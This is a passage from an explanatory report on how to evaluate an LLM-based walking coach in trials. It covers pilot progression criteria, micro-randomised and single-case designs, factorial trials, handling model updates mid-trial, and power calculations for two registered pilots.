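| People enrolled per month | Under 6 | 6–9 | 10 or more | 12 (green) |
| Participants with final step data | Under 60% | 60–79% | 80% or more | 51 of 60, or 85% (green) |
| Pacer group members who complete at least eight of 12 weekly check-ins | Under 40% | 40–59% | 60% or more | 14 of 30, or 47% (amber) |

After the amber result, the main trial would need about 2,000 people instead of 1,210 if only 47% of the group benefit, because the average effect would fall to 0.47 × 0.3 = 0.14. The developers might interview people who stopped, find that the check-ins were repetitive, and try a shorter version before going further.

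They should not decide by the colours alone, because the 95% interval for 14 out of 30 runs from about 30% to 64%, which covers parts of all three bands. The table leaves out Pacer's effect on steps because a pilot's estimate of it is too unreliable to justify a decision.

Real trials use similar criteria. *A randomised controlled trial to investigate the feasibility and acceptability*, which tested small changes to diet and activity, set green at 80% retention and at least 16 new participants a month. For recruitment, red is "less than 11" and amber starts at 12, so the thresholds don't cover a rate of exactly 11. In *E-PAtS trial*, a protocol for a trial of support for families, green also requires at least half of the carers approached to consent.

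The timing of a pilot's success criteria matters as much as the thresholds themselves. *Tele-Group Cognitive Behavioural Family Intervention for Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders and Their Caregivers* reports that its researchers set their criteria retrospectively. Such criteria can help in planning the next trial, but they are a weak test of the pilot, because a team that has seen its results can set the thresholds just below them.

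### Randomising the same person many times

In a micro-randomised trial, researchers repeatedly randomise whether the same person gets a particular kind of help. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* calls these moments "decision points" and the short-term results that researchers measure after them "proximal outcomes".

HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, is the standard example. Forty-four adults used it for six weeks. Up to five times a day, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion and, if so, whether to suggest a walk or a break from sitting. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a later analysis of the data, explains that users chose the times, about two and a half hours apart, and that the app sent nothing if its sensors showed that the person was already walking. With up to 210 decision points per person, the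 study could compare thousands of half-hours:

| Compared with no suggestion | Extra steps in the next 30 minutes, on average | Extra steps at the start of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any suggestion | 35 (14%), p = 0.06 | 167 (66%) |
| Suggestion to walk | 59 (24%), p = 0.02 | 271 (107%) |
| Suggestion to break up sitting | No detectable effect | – |

This is causal evidence from a small sample, and it is useful for design. The developers learned that suggestions to walk were worth keeping, that suggestions about sitting had no detectable effect, and that people gradually stopped responding. A study that lasted only a few days would have made the suggestions look far more effective than they were.

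But the result covers only the half hour after each suggestion. Five suggestions a day at 35 steps each would add at most 175 steps a day, and fewer if people took a planned walk earlier. Everyone had the app, so the trial can't show whether six weeks of HeartSteps made people more active than they would have been without it. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a year-long successor that has the same limitation because it also has a single group.

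This design suits an LLM coach's notifications better than its conversations. Song and colleagues used it to compare messages, including one from an LLM that encouraged a person with exams to log short walks between study sessions, but they measured ratings instead of steps. Conversations are harder to randomise day by day because their effects last. If Maria and Pacer plan her whole week on Monday, she still has the plan on Tuesday, even if she is randomised not to chat that day.

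### Single-case experiments

A single-case experiment follows one person, or a few people separately, through periods with and without the coach. In the simplest version, Maria would use Pacer for two weeks, go without it for two, then repeat the cycle. If her steps rose each time she started using Pacer and fell each time she stopped, coincidence would be unlikely to explain the pattern. As in a run-in and withdrawal design, though, habits that continued after she stopped using Pacer would hide its effect.

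Staggered starting dates avoid this problem. Suppose five people begin with a step counter and then start Pacer one at a time, in random order, in weeks 3 to 7. If each person's steps rise in the week their coaching begins, the season can't easily explain the rises.

The five people could have received the five dates in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. If Pacer had no effect, the actual order would have a 1 in 120 chance of fitting the data better than all the others, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. With three people there are six orders, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.17.

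Five people can therefore provide evidence that a coach had an effect on them, if the effect is large and quick enough to stand out from ordinary variation, but they can't show how much it would help the average user. Daily data from watches make this design cheap, and it would suit a team that wants to test a new version of its coach before paying for a pilot.

### Testing features separately

The four-group factorial trial that could separate the effect of Bloom's chat from that of its personalised features would also need fewer participants than two separate trials. To detect an effect of 0.3 for each feature, separate trials would need 352 people each, or 704 in all. A factorial trial can answer both questions with 352 in total, because each comparison uses everyone, 176 with the feature and 176 without.

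The saving disappears if researchers want to know whether the chat works better alongside personalised plans. To find out, they must compare two differences, each based on half the sample, so the standard error doubles. Detecting a difference of 0.3 between the two effects would take four times as many people, or about 1,400.

Guastaferro and Pfammatter describe the Multiphase Optimization Strategy (MOST), a framework that uses such trials. A team tests a product's features, keeps the best combination it can afford, and then compares the finished product with a suitable alternative in a randomised trial. Murray and colleagues suggest goals such as finding the most effective version that costs less than $100 per participant. If Pacer's chat used most of that budget but added only 50 steps a day, the developers might drop it and spend the money on better plans.

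*Investigating intervention components and exploring states of receptivity for a smartphone app* applies the same principle to Ally, a walking app that 274 insurance customers installed. The researchers planned to keep only the components that proved effective. A factorial trial can guide this choice, but the final comparison is still needed, because a product made of its best components may be no better than what people already use.

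### When the model changes before the trial ends

The usual objection to large trials of LLM coaches is that the results will arrive too late. Murray and colleagues made the same point using an imaginary iPhone app whose development and evaluation began in 2008. Its trial might take five or six years to publish, and by then the app would feel out of date or no longer run. Even a fairly quick trial of Pacer, with a year of recruitment, 12 weeks of coaching and six months of analysis, would take nearly two years.

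Researchers could test the coaching method instead of a particular model. They would define what has to stay the same, such as weekly plans and asking before advising, and let the rest improve. Murray and colleagues describe a related idea from drug and medical device regulation called "substantial equivalence". If a trial had shown that one mindfulness app relieved depression, the developers of a similar app would only have to show that it was equivalent, using data on use and adherence, for example. With an LLM coach, it is hard to know which parts would have to match.

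Trials can also allow updates under rules set in advance. The protocol might permit a new model after six months if it passes the same safety and coaching tests as the old one. The comparison would remain fair, and the result would apply to Pacer as a service its developers maintain, which is what a clinic would buy. Researchers could report the effects before and after the switch, but a trial of ordinary size would rarely detect a difference between them.

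The third possibility is to keep randomising. Whenever a new model arrives, the team randomly assigns new users to the old version or the new one. This shows directly whether the update helps, but it needs a large number of users and only compares the two versions. A team could compare ten versions of Pacer this way and still not know whether any of them was better than a step counter, unless some people continued to get the step counter.

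Planned updates seem the most practical choice for most teams. They require no more participants than an ordinary trial, and the team doesn't need to know exactly why the coach works.

### Pilots now on the register

Two registered pilots are examples of what researchers are planning. Stanford's will send 50 adults daily text messages for 14 days, according to Tundra Space's *LLM-Generated Coaching Prompts*, an entry in a directory of clinical research. Each person gets personalised messages from an LLM for one week and generic ones for the other, in either order. The LLM writes the messages in advance, so the pilot doesn't test conversation with an LLM.

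The study has been slow to start. DecenTrialz's March 2025 entry, *LLM-Generated Coaching Prompts*, listed the study as running from June to December 2025. By January 2026, the start had moved to 20 February 2026 and the end to 1 December 2026. The January entry lists the study as not yet recruiting and has no results.

Comparing participants with themselves gives a 50-person study more statistical power, but probably not enough. If single-day steps have a standard deviation of 3,500 and a correlation of 0.5 between days, the study has 80% power to detect a difference of about 520 steps a day. In PEARL, messages chosen by a learning algorithm led to only 147 more steps a day than random ones. The Stanford pilot's stated aim is to evaluate whether personalised messages can increase activity, but it could do this only if the effect were unusually large. Its other aim, to inform future versions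 of the My Heart Counts app, is much more realistic.

The Hong Kong Polytechnic University is running the other pilot, with 84 adults aged 65 or over in two groups. DecenTrialz's *A Pilot Randomized Controlled Trial of Chatbot Use in Older Adults* describes an "AI-based chatbot" for diet and exercise, without specifying whether it uses an LLM. The researchers exclude anyone who lives with another participant, a sensible way to stop spouses from passing on the chatbot's advice to each other. As of September 2025, the study was still recruiting and the entry had no results.

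The pilot aims to assess the chatbot's acceptability and "preliminary effectiveness". A sample of 84 is enough to learn a good deal about whether older adults will use a chatbot, but even with no dropout it gives 80% power only for effects of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, twice the average effect of phone-based exercise programmes. The pilot could easily miss a useful effect, and if it finds a statistically significant one, the estimate will probably be too high.
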